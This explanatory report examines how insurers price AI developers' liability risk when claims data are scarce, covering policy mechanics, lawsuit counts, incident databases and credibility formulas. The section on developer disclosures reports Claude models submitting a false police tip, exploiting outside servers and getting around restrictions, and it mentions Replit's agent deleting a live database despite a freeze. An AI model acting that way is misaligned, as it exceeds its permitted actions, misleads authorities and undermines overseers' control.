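# Bespoke underwriting of AI developers when loss data are scarce

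## What is underwriting, and what do AI developers want insured?

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. For most small businesses, the decision is almost automatic. The insurer looks up the firm's trade, turnover and location in a price table based on the past losses of thousands of similar firms. AI developers do not fit such tables because there are few of them, their products change within months, and insurers have settled hardly any claims. The alternative is bespoke underwriting, in which the insurer assesses one applicant and sets terms and a price for that applicant alone.

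### How a policy works

An insurance policy is a contract in which the buyer (the policyholder) pays a fixed sum in advance (the premium), and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses that arise during the term, usually a year. A claim is the policyholder's request for that payment. The policyholder bears the first part of each loss (the retention), and the insurer pays the rest up to a maximum (the limit). The limit often applies to all the year's claims combined.

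Suppose an AI developer has a retention of $250,000 and a limit of $5 million, and a customer wins $2 million from it in court. The developer pays $250,000 and the insurer pays $1.75 million. If the customer wins $8 million, the developer pays the first $250,000, the insurer pays $5 million, and the developer pays the remaining $2.75 million. These figures assume that the retention does not count toward the limit, which is how *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-insured retention. The report has co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, but its lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up.

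An insurer can promise millions for a much smaller premium because it sells many policies. If it insures 10,000 bakeries, each with a 1% chance a year of a fire that costs $100,000, it should expect about 100 fires and $10 million in claims a year, or $1,000 per bakery. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a typical year strays from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 fires. The count will therefore fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 19 years out of 20, and a premium somewhat above $1,000 will cover claims, running costs and a profit. If the insurer covers only ten such bakeries at $1,000 each, it will have no fires in about nine years out of ten, but a single fire will cost ten times the premiums it collected that year.

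This arithmetic works only if the fires are independent. If the correlation between any two bakeries is just 0.01, perhaps because they all bought the same oven, the standard deviation for the 10,000 rises from 10 fires to about 100. That is as large as the expected number of fires, and insuring more bakeries hardly helps. AI deployments also share suppliers. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. Insurers also have to hold capital against bad years, typically enough to absorb a loss expected once in 200 years, and the investors who supply it want a return. An unpredictable risk therefore costs more to insure than a predictable one with the same average loss.

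Pooling also goes wrong if the insurer does not know how risky each developer is. Suppose half of a group of developers are careful and lose $50,000 a year on average, while the other half are careless and lose $150,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $100,000. The careful developers notice that they are overpaying and begin to leave, which raises the average loss among those who stay and forces the insurer to raise the premium. If this continues, only the careless remain, each paying $150,000. Economists call this adverse selection. AI developers do seem to differ greatly in ways that are hard to see from outside. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were similar in capability and age, but the results varied dramatically, apparently mostly because the companies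 had built different safeguards.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Retentions exist partly to limit it, since they leave the policyholder with a stake in every claim. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that insurance can still make firms safer overall if they had too little reason to take care beforehand. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, which benefits an insurer that covers most of the street but not the owner. Trout works at AIUC, though the research predates the job. The essay replies to the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards developers for reducing risk. The dispute depends largely on whether underwriters can tell a careful developer from a careless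 one. Trout thinks even a crude premium would do some good, because it would rise with the scale of deployment and so discourage excessive deployment.

### Who makes the decision

Miranda Bogen and Tina Park, in a paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US technology policy nonprofit, divide an insurer's work among actuaries, lawyers and underwriters. *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026) summarises their account. Actuaries estimate how likely losses are and how much they will cost, using assumptions and data about similar risks when past losses are few. Lawyers negotiate the wording that separates what the insurer will pay for from what it will not, which is harder when courts have decided few cases. Underwriters apply these estimates and this wording to the company seeking cover. They decide whether to insure it and at what price, require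 safeguards, and exclude risks that look too dangerous.

According to Dawson and Wahl, underwriters often do this "through bespoke processes because field-wide data remains scarce". This is plausible, but they write for Armilla, a company that sells AI insurance based on this kind of individual assessment.

Brokers act for the buyer rather than the insurer. They assemble the application, take it to several insurers, compare the offers and help when there is a claim. They usually earn a commission, which is a percentage of the premium. *An Insurance Broker for Every Small Business* (2026) describes how the smallest policies rarely bring in enough commission to pay for the patient, continuing help that their owners need. This is presumably a problem for a five-person AI start-up but not for OpenAI.

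In new kinds of insurance, the underwriter may work for a managing general agent rather than the insurer. This is a specialist firm that accepts applicants and sets terms on an insurer's behalf, while the insurer remains responsible for paying claims. Trout and colleagues note that such agents are common in cyber insurance and increasingly common in AI insurance, where ordinary insurers may lack the technical expertise.

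### Three ways to set a price

The simplest way to price insurance is with a class rate. The insurer sorts applicants into classes, such as restaurants in one city, and charges everyone in a class the same rate per unit of exposure, the measured amount of risky activity. At $4 per $1,000 of revenue, a restaurant with $1 million in revenue pays $4,000. Class rates are normal for homes and small shops, where there are many similar policyholders and each premium is too small to cover the cost of examining the policyholder closely.

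For larger businesses, underwriters commonly start from a class rate and adjust it for the individual business, for example lowering it for a sprinkler system or raising it for a bad claims history. Insurers can also adjust rates for whole towns. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how insurers grade each community on how rigorously it enforces its building code and set prices accordingly. This method requires a sound class rate and some evidence that the features that earn a discount reduce losses.

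Where neither exists, the underwriter sets a rate by judgement, using engineering reports, losses from comparable risks, hypothetical scenarios and a sense of what competitors would charge. Ocean-going ships and satellites are traditionally rated this way. Bespoke underwriting of AI developers mostly is too, but the boundary is blurred because an underwriter may start with the rate for an ordinary software company and then adjust it so much that the starting point hardly matters.

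Novel risks in the United States tend to go first to the "excess and surplus" market, where surplus lines insurers can write and price a contract for a single buyer without filing it with the state regulator. An insurer with an ordinary state licence generally has to file its rates and policy wording and justify them. That is hard for a new technology, because there is little data to support the rates and the wording may need to change within the year. If a surplus lines insurer fails, however, the state funds that pay the claims of failed insurers usually do not cover its policyholders, so the broker must normally show first that licensed insurers declined the risk. Once enough losses have accumulated to support a filed rate, the business can move to the ordinary market.

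### What developers want covered

Most of what an AI developer fears is a lawsuit. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, set out four relevant routes to liability in US law:

- negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care
- products liability, for injuries that a defective product causes
- the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care
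- an employer's liability for its employees, which courts might extend to AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision)

If a system isn't capable enough for its task, or pursues goals that conflict with the user's, liability is expected to fall mainly on developers and providers. If a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm, the user is liable but may be unable to pay, which raises the question of whether victims can recover damages from the developer.

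Insurers cover these dangers under separate policies, called lines. Commercial general liability insurance pays for injuries to other people and damage to their property. The clearest AI examples so far are wrongful-death suits, which Trout and colleagues think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

Errors and omissions insurance pays when a company's professional service or technology product fails and costs a customer money. For example, Replit's software-writing agent deleted a live database and created about 4,000 fake records, despite instructions to freeze all changes. A customer that lost business as a result could claim against Replit, and Replit could claim under this type of policy.

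Cyber insurance covers break-ins and outages, including the cost of investigating them and restoring systems. Trout and colleagues give the example of Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, which has more than 40,000 users. An autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli and within two hours could read and alter its database, including the instructions that govern the AI.

Directors and officers insurance protects the people who run a company against claims that they managed it badly or misled investors. For example, it might cover a claim by shareholders who lost money after executives announced that a model was ready for hospitals when their own tests showed otherwise.

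The largest bill has come from intellectual property claims. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books and is reportedly using some of its own funds, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

Some developers also want cover for promises they make to customers. A company that sells an invoice-reading agent might guarantee an error rate below 2% and offer refunds if the agent does worse. Insuring the guarantee makes it more valuable to a cautious buyer. Trout sees demand for such cover as the main reason for the new AI insurance start-ups, since young vendors are trying to win large clients who cannot easily judge an unproven product.

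Real cases do not always fit one line of insurance. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the lawyer Thomas Bentz asks whether a bodily injury caused by an AI program belongs under general liability or cyber insurance. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements in Google's AI search results. Trout and colleagues report that the statements cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. One could call that a faulty product or an injury to reputation, and the answer may decide which insurer pays.

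Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already cover much of it "silently", meaning that they do not mention AI and so do not exclude it. Trout and colleagues agree that most cover today is silent, but think older policies are poorly suited to agents that cause harm against their developers' wishes. Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about many current policies, but developers cannot rely on silent cover for long, because insurers can add exclusions at renewal and some have begun to do so.

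### Frontier and downstream developers

How much an underwriter can use other companies' experience depends on the kind of developer applying. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Downstream developers build products on models that others trained, as Cursor does for programming, ElevenLabs for voice and Harvey for legal work. A bank that only uses such a product is neither kind of developer, but it may also want insurance.

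Frontier developers resemble the ten bakeries, except that a single loss could cost billions. Trout's longer paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), notes that such cover is concentrated on a few developers. Demand already exceeds supply. Tufts Now cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as its potential litigation costs might require. With so few policyholders, an insurer cannot base its premiums on a meaningful average and must rely almost entirely on its assessment of each developer.

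Trout and colleagues think there are enough downstream developers for insurers to pool their risks. AIUC has a commercial reason to be optimistic about this, and the risks in the pool vary. A coding agent that might erase a start-up's own software poses a very different risk from a voice agent that might give a large company's customers bad financial advice. Insurers can still spread losses from mistakes that downstream developers make separately, such as omitting a safeguard or misconfiguring a tool, but not losses from a defect in a model that many of them share. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from such upstream failures for now.

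## What records of AI losses and incidents exist?

To work out a cost of $1,000 per bakery, the insurer needed to know how many fires there were, what they cost, and how many bakeries it had covered for how long. It couldn't set a price without the last number, because 100 fires a year would be one for every 100 bakeries if it covered 10,000, but one for every two if it covered 200. For AI developers, most records supply only one of these numbers, and the only kind that could supply all of them is private and has almost no entries.

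### Public databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near misses that volunteers compile mainly from news stories. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies the entries. The insurance broker Gallagher uses the tracker to show that incidents with direct losses above $1 million have increased steadily since late 2022. Some entries therefore have a rough dollar figure, but they lack a measure of exposure, because a journalist who writes about a chatbot's mistake rarely knows how many conversations the chatbot had that month.

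Trout and colleagues treat the database's count of incidents as a minimum, since an incident gets in only if the press covers it or someone submits it. Companies seldom publicise failures in their own operations, and they may not notice them, because an agent can keep producing plausible but wrong output without crashing. An accounting agent that misclassifies invoices for three months probably won't make the news the way a teenager's death does, although an errors and omissions insurer might have to pay for the mistakes. The database also includes diffuse harms to society that are of no interest to an insurer because nobody can sue over them.

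Researchers who need more detailed data have had to use substitutes. According to Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, histories of closed claims for AI agents do not yet exist, so they tested their pricing method on 25,000 simulated episodes and 1,000 real records of coding agents at work. They also used 10,037 incidents from VCDB, a public database of cybersecurity incidents, to check whether their categories covered the losses that occur in practice. That check cannot measure how often AI agents cause such losses.

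### Lawsuits

Counts of AI-related lawsuits differ by a factor of almost ten, even though court filings are public and dated and so should be easier to count. Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed some 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024, citing an April 2026 article in The Information, a technology news site, about insurers winning approval for AI exclusions. The growth figure probably originated with Testudo, which compiles AI litigation data and, as The Royal Gazette notes, sells AI liability insurance. Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025* gives Testudo's own, similar figure.

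The 800 is harder to explain. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes a report, produced by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re with Testudo and MIT, that counted just over 700 US lawsuits over generative AI in total from 2020 to 2025. If that running total grew by 137% in the last year, it stood at about 295 at the end of 2024, which leaves about 405 suits for 2025. If annual filings grew instead, by 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025, then 2025 had at most about 415. Either figure is roughly half of 800. The Information may have included suits over other kinds of AI, or mistaken a running total for one year's filings. "Consumer" also looks like the wrong word if Testudo is the source, because the largest categories in its data are patent (11.9%) and copyright (11.2%) infringement.

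Other counts are lower still. The consulting firm J.S. Held (2026) recorded 73 new AI suits in the first half of 2026, which it put at 86% of the total for 2025. That implies about 85 suits in 2025, and Ocean Tomo gives 84. Trout and colleagues took 415 entries from a George Washington University database, removed four duplicates and kept the 217 cases that involved generative or frontier AI. Plaintiffs filed 173 of these between 2023 and 2025.

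| Count | Period | Suits | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout and colleagues, citing The Information | 2025 | about 800 | US consumer suits over AI |
| Risk & Insurance, from Testudo's data | 2025 | about 400 (calculated) | US suits over generative AI |
| J.S. Held | 2025 | about 85 (calculated) | AI suits across technologies and jurisdictions |
| Trout and colleagues, using the university database | 2023–2025 | 173 | Generative and frontier AI, mostly US |

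An underwriter can safely conclude that litigation is increasing, but can't tell how much of it there is. A lawsuit is only an allegation. Many lawsuits end months or years later in settlements for undisclosed amounts, and the count leaves out disputes that companies settle before anyone goes to court. Court records also don't show how many developers were at risk of a suit but didn't face one.

### Insurers' claims files

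Claims files show what happened and what the insurer paid, including legal costs. Together with records of policies sold, they let the insurer measure frequency, severity and exposure. But the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve writes in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that AI liability claims are "still sparse".

Some existing AI claims are also hard to find. Testudo's chief executive told S&P Global that traditional underwriters are already paying for generative AI losses under policies that cover them silently, meaning without mentioning AI. An insurer that files a claim over a chatbot's bad advice under professional liability, without labeling it as AI-related, may have to reread old files to find it. Trout and colleagues cite a fact sheet from the broker Aon for the estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as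 of March 2026.

The usual measures of exposure also fit AI poorly. Proeve notes that standard technology policies base the premium on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. By those measures, a company testing an agent with ten users looks the same as a company of equal size whose agent answers a million customer calls. Claims files also omit what companies pay from their own funds, including losses below the retention, losses that no policy covered, and the copyright settlement Anthropic is paying.

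### Reports that the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The definition is narrow, covering deaths and injuries that follow from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an agent corrupted a customer's accounts and caused a $5 million loss, the incident would not normally count. Most downstream developers have no duty to report at all.

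California keeps individual reports out of its public records. The first annual summary, with anonymised totals, is not due until January 2027, so insurers do not yet have an official count. Even with those totals, they could not calculate incident frequency without knowing the number of models in use.

The rules may expand. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It also says California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). On November 18, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight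 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The EU's AI Act covers more ordinary uses of AI. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents, and the Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. However, an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, insurers may not benefit much, because Trout and colleagues expect much of the data to go only to regulators.

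### What developers disclose themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish some figures on misuse, such as the number of reports they send to the US clearing house for child abuse material. Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. These figures mix harms that happened with harms the companies prevented, and they don't include dollar values.

Anthropic's report of October 9, 2026 on unintended actions by its Claude models is more useful to an underwriter. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the report's best-known case, which began on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Claude filled in the form as a witness who remembered someone "matching the description" near the scene, although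 the site contained no description.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions did not prevent this because they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. In other cases, Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that was for sale. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

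The police's notification email went to spam, and nobody investigated the tip. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

This episode would not appear in any claims file, because nobody had an apparent financial loss to claim for. An underwriter could still learn a good deal from it. Claude did something its instructions did not cover, and Anthropic's monitoring did not detect it for ten weeks, during which neither side knew that anything had happened. The delay in detection may matter more for a premium, since an agent that repeats a mistake for ten weeks can do far more damage than one stopped the next day.

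The underwriter would also want to know how many web pages Claude visited without incident. Anthropic has sometimes published figures of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which models under evaluation had reached the open internet by mistake. It found four, or one per 120 million transcripts. But all four came from evaluations built by a single outside partner, so most of the 481 million transcripts are probably of little use for estimating the danger. An earlier review covered a narrower set of more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Measured against those records, the same four cases give a rate of about one in 35,000. The count of four is also debatable, since one case consists of four separate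 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website.

Voluntary disclosure also makes candid developers look worse than a company that never searched its logs and so would have nothing to report.

### Are incidents growing more slowly than use?

AIUC has tried to combine several of these records into a rate like road deaths per mile driven. Its analysis, in an appendix to Trout and colleagues' report, divides an index of incidents by an index of use.

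The incident index averages the growth of four series: AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. The usage index averages the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. Both indices start at 1 in 2023.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Taking square roots gives annual increases of about 94% and 339%, which AIUC rounds to 100% and 350%. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, since 3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196.

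This result does not depend on any single series. If AIUC leaves out any one series, the 2025 ratio is between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. Leaving out one or two series gives 45 versions, and the ratio falls in 44 of them. It rises sharply in the version that drops both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which leaves only the companies' own disclosures. AIUC attributes this rise partly to missing data for 2023.

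Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three annual data points are too few to establish a trend statistically. The incident index combines actual harms, thwarted misuse and unproven allegations, and they call its validity weak. The usage data mostly describe consumers, although their report is mainly about businesses. They also suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become too ordinary to make the news. That could lower the ratio without AI becoming any safer. A four-fifths fall in the share of incidents recorded would account for the entire decline.

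One comparison in the appendix uses only OpenAI's data. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports therefore fell by only about 12% relative to messages, whereas the combined index falls by more than half in an average year. OpenAI may have become better at detecting misuse, which would hide some real improvement, but both figures in this comparison at least cover the same product.

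Even if the 80% fall is real, it measures the frequency of incidents, not their cost. If the average incident became five times as expensive over the same period, the expected loss per unit of use would barely change. Trout and colleagues believe the worst losses are growing. They also conclude from the index that premiums should track how much a policyholder uses AI. An insurer that ignored a 19-fold increase in use could face nearly four times as many incidents for the same premium.

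### Pooling the records

Each company sees only its own failures, so an obvious remedy is to combine what they know. Anaesthetists in the United States did this with some success. Insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded to the rising malpractice premiums of the 1970s by setting up the Closed Claims Project, which pools confidential files on claims that insurers have closed. Reviewers look for patterns in what went wrong and recommend safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted these practices got premium reductions of 15% to 25%.

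Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Premiums also fell substantially, even though the average payment per paid claim rose. Trout and colleagues write that the project is widely regarded as a major cause of the improvement. Equipment and drugs also improved over the same decades, so the project presumably wasn't the only cause.

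The project's files contain only cases that led to claims, so they could not show how often anaesthesia goes wrong, but they were valuable for showing why. A pool of AI claims might be useful in the same way. For example, insurers might learn from it that most database deletions involved agents with unrestricted access, long before they could learn how often agents delete databases.

Cyber insurers were slower to cooperate. Major carriers formed CyberAcuView, which analyses its members' combined data, only in 2021, when the market was about two decades old. Trout and colleagues blame the lack of shared data for some of the market's narrow policies and volatile premiums.

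Competition explains much of the delay in pooling claims data. Insurers in a new line of business hope to price risks that their rivals can't, and sharing their claims data would give away part of that advantage. The McCarran-Ferguson Act allows insurers to pool claims data, so US antitrust law isn't the obstacle.

Developers have reasons to keep incidents secret, since a log of near misses could damage a company's reputation or help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about a danger. Proeve adds that policyholders fear an insurer will use their data against them in a dispute over a claim. Insurers sometimes prefer not to look for weaknesses. Proeve learned while working in cyber insurance that an insurer can be sued if it finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have helped policyholders hide damaging information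 to protect them from lawsuits.

For this reason they don't think voluntary sharing will be enough. They want insurers to build a shared database, governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to consider collecting anonymous reports of other incidents. The NIST system would be modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. CSIS also proposes a NIST database modelled on the aviation system. It considers this database the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on. Proeve would put an independent body between insurers and policyholders, much as a credit rating agency stands between lenders and borrowers.

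Trout and colleagues' preliminary list of what a shared database should contain includes the type of system, the cause of the failure and the estimated loss, but not how much the system was used. Insurers would have to get usage data separately, perhaps from the companies that provide the models.

AI loss data lose their value within months, so hoarding them makes less sense than in other lines of insurance. But that rapid loss of value also makes a pool less useful if it takes a year to assemble. The incentives to contribute are uneven, because a start-up such as AIUC, with little claims history of its own, has more to gain from a common database than the established insurers that would have to fill it.

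## Why do standard rate tables fail for AI developers?

Even a complete, shared record of AI losses would not be enough to build a rate table. Tables work for bakeries because there are thousands of similar ones, their fires are mostly independent, ovens change little from year to year, a fire rarely destroys more than a few buildings, and the law on who pays is long established. AI developers fall short on all of these conditions, and frontier developers fall much further short than downstream ones.

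### The insurability criteria

Insurers assess new risks against a standard checklist that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Of the nine criteria CSIS lists, five are actuarial and cover the randomness of losses, the largest possible loss, the average loss, how often losses occur, and whether the buyer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. The other four are whether the premium is adequate, whether the limit is acceptable, whether public policy allows the cover, and whether the law allows it.

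The Geneva Association (2025), an insurer-funded think tank, applied the checklist to generative AI and rated each criterion green, yellow or red. Its summary lists the largest possible loss, the average loss and the information gap as the worst problems. CSIS's opening summary lists loss frequency instead of the average loss, but its later discussion matches the Geneva ratings. The difference matters because a shortage of claims tends to ease over time. The Geneva Association expects that generative AI will produce enough losses to measure in the medium term, but waiting will not reduce the largest possible loss.

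The Geneva Association rates older, narrower AI, such as systems that classify or predict, as fairly insurable, though it calls its ratings subjective. Systems that produce open-ended output for almost any purpose are harder to insure because the possible harms and the policyholders vary so much.

The information gap affects rate tables because they can only sort applicants by features that insurers can easily check, such as whether a bakery has sprinklers. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, whose organisers warned that most answers rested on opinion because insurers collected little data on how their clients used AI. The Geneva Association's survey of 600 business insurance buyers found more demand for AI cover among firms that had already suffered severe AI failures. That looks like adverse selection, although those firms may also have become more careful.

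### Six developers and no catastrophe

Suppose six frontier developers have each operated for four years, or 24 developer-years in all, and none has had a catastrophic accident, meaning one that cost other people over $1 billion. It is tempting to conclude that such accidents are rare. But if they happen independently at a steady rate of r per developer per year, the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, gives a probability of e^(−24r) that none will happen. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

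e^(−24r) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / 24 ≈ 3/24 = 12.5% a year

If six developers go four years without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the annual accident rate per developer is about 12.5%. But the six would also have no accidents in four years about 30% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and 79% of the time if it were 1%. Four years without an accident are therefore very little evidence about which rate is right. For a policy that pays $1 billion per accident, expected claims are $125 million a year at the upper bound and $10 million at a rate of 1%.

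The insurer would need about 300 developer-years without an accident to bring the bound below 1%. With six developers, that would take 50 years. If one of the six did have an accident, the obvious estimate would be 1/24, or about 4% a year, but a 90% confidence interval would still run from 0.2% to 20%.

Even the 12.5% is generous, because it treats the six developers as independent, although they train similar models by similar methods and could share a blind spot. The figure also depends on what the insurer counts as a catastrophe. If lawsuits over training data count, the record already includes a loss, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

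### How much should five claims count?

Actuaries don't have to choose between trusting a few claims and ignoring them. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a standard teaching text, give the usual compromise:

estimate = Z × observed losses + (1 − Z) × other information

Z is the credibility of the observed losses, a weight between 0 and 1. If carpenters' recent injuries suggest a rate of $5 and the current rate is $10, a Z of 0.25 gives a new rate of $8.75.

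One common formula for the weight is Z = n/(n + k), where n is the amount of experience, for example in years. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* defines k as the variance that comes from luck (how much one policyholder's results vary from year to year) divided by the variance of the policyholders' true averages (how much they really differ). If n is measured in years, then k is the number of years at which a policyholder's own record gets half the weight.

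Suppose half of all developers average 0.1 claims a year and the other half average 0.3, so the overall average is 0.2. For Poisson counts the variance equals the mean, so the variance from luck is 0.2. Each group's true average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between developers is 0.1², or 0.01. Then k = 0.2/0.01 = 20 years. A developer with four years and no claims gets a Z of 4/24, and its expected rate falls only from 0.2 to 0.17 claims a year. Looking at each developer separately is more useful when developers differ more. If the two halves instead averaged 0.02 and 0.5 claims a year, k would be about 4.5 years and the same record would get a Z of 0.47.

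A low Z is not a serious problem for a new bakery, because the remaining weight goes to the average for all bakeries. AI developers have no such average, so the remaining weight goes to someone's judgement. Calculating k also requires claims from many developers. Open Actuarial Textbooks notes that actuaries sometimes choose k by judgement even in established lines.

An older method first sets the number of claims needed for full weight. A common standard is a 90% chance that the observed number of claims falls within 5% of the true average. A Poisson count that averages n has a standard deviation of √n, and about 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. So 1.645√n can be no more than 0.05n, which means n must be at least (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. With fewer claims, the weight is the square root of the number of claims divided by 1,082, so five claims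 get a weight of √(5/1,082), or about 0.07.

Mahler and Dean show that if four houses in 100 have a claim each year, an insurer needs about 27,000 house-years to reach 1,082 claims. Six frontier developers with 0.2 claims a year each would take about 900 years to have that many. These figures are only for estimating how often claims occur. To estimate the total cost of claims to the same standard, the insurer needs 1,082 × (1 + c²) claims, where c is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their mean. If c is 3, that is 10,820 claims.

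The 1,082 standard is probably too strict for AI, however. *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (Mahler, 1986) offers a rule of thumb that full weight should require about eight times k, with k converted into claims. In the first example above, k is 20 years, or four expected claims, which suggests a standard of 32 claims and a weight of about 40% for five claims. The square-root rule accounts only for how stable the claims data are, while n/(n + k) also accounts for how poor the alternative is. When the alternative is a guess, five real claims deserve more than 7% of the weight, though they are hardly enough to set a price on their own.

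### Old losses and new models

All of these calculations depend on a steady underlying rate. Open Actuarial Textbooks explicitly assumes that the policyholder's exposure to loss does not change over time. Trout and colleagues, writing in July 2026, report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months. If that continues, the agents at the end of a one-year policy will handle tasks eight times as long as those at the start. If an insurer uses claims from 2025 to price a policy for 2027, task length at that rate will have doubled six times in between, a 64-fold increase.

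An eightfold increase in capability doesn't mean an eightfold increase in risk. A model that can work alone for longer can do more damage before anyone checks it, and customers will trust it with more valuable tasks. But it may also make fewer mistakes on the tasks it already had, and developers add safeguards between versions. AIUC's index, despite its weaknesses, suggested that incidents were growing more slowly than use, but Trout and colleagues cite experiments in which capability improved faster than reliability. An insurer could adjust for risk that rose by a known amount each year, much as it does for inflation, but here it doesn't know whether risk is rising or falling.

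For the same reason, more years of data would not by themselves solve the problem. Suppose a year of experience loses half its value as evidence every 12 months, which is much slower than the growth in task length might suggest. Even an endless record then counts for no more than 1.44 years of current experience (1/ln 2). For the six frontier developers, four years without a catastrophe would count as about eight developer-years rather than 24, and the upper bound on the catastrophe rate would rise from 12.5% to 37%. With only six developers, no amount of waiting would bring that bound below 1%. The insurer would need about 208 such developers operating at the same time.

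The 12-month half-life is only an illustration, and it is probably too short for some losses, since the way copyright disputes arise doesn't change with every model. But actuaries know the effect well. Mahler's *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters* uses baseball teams' won-lost records as a stand-in for claims histories, and finds that changes in the teams' underlying quality greatly affect how much weight past results deserve.

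A developer's risk can also change during the policy period. A developer that buys cover for a customer-service agent in January may let it issue refunds in March. Other businesses, such as bakeries, can also take on new hazards mid-policy, but few do.

### Losses with no typical size

To turn a number of claims into a premium, an insurer needs an average cost per claim. CSIS argues that generative AI has no stable average, and cites four amounts: CAD 812 for an Air Canada chatbot's false promise of a refund, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to fraudsters who impersonated its executives with deepfakes, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Removing the Anthropic settlement alone cuts the average from about $409 million to $45 million.

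CSIS wrongly attributes all four cases to AI systems that confidently generate false content. Arup lost money to a fraud in which the AI did what the criminals wanted, and Anthropic's settlement was over pirated books. The Google figure is what a plaintiff demanded, not what anyone paid. A sensible insurer would put these cases in separate classes, each with a narrower range of amounts but far fewer claims.

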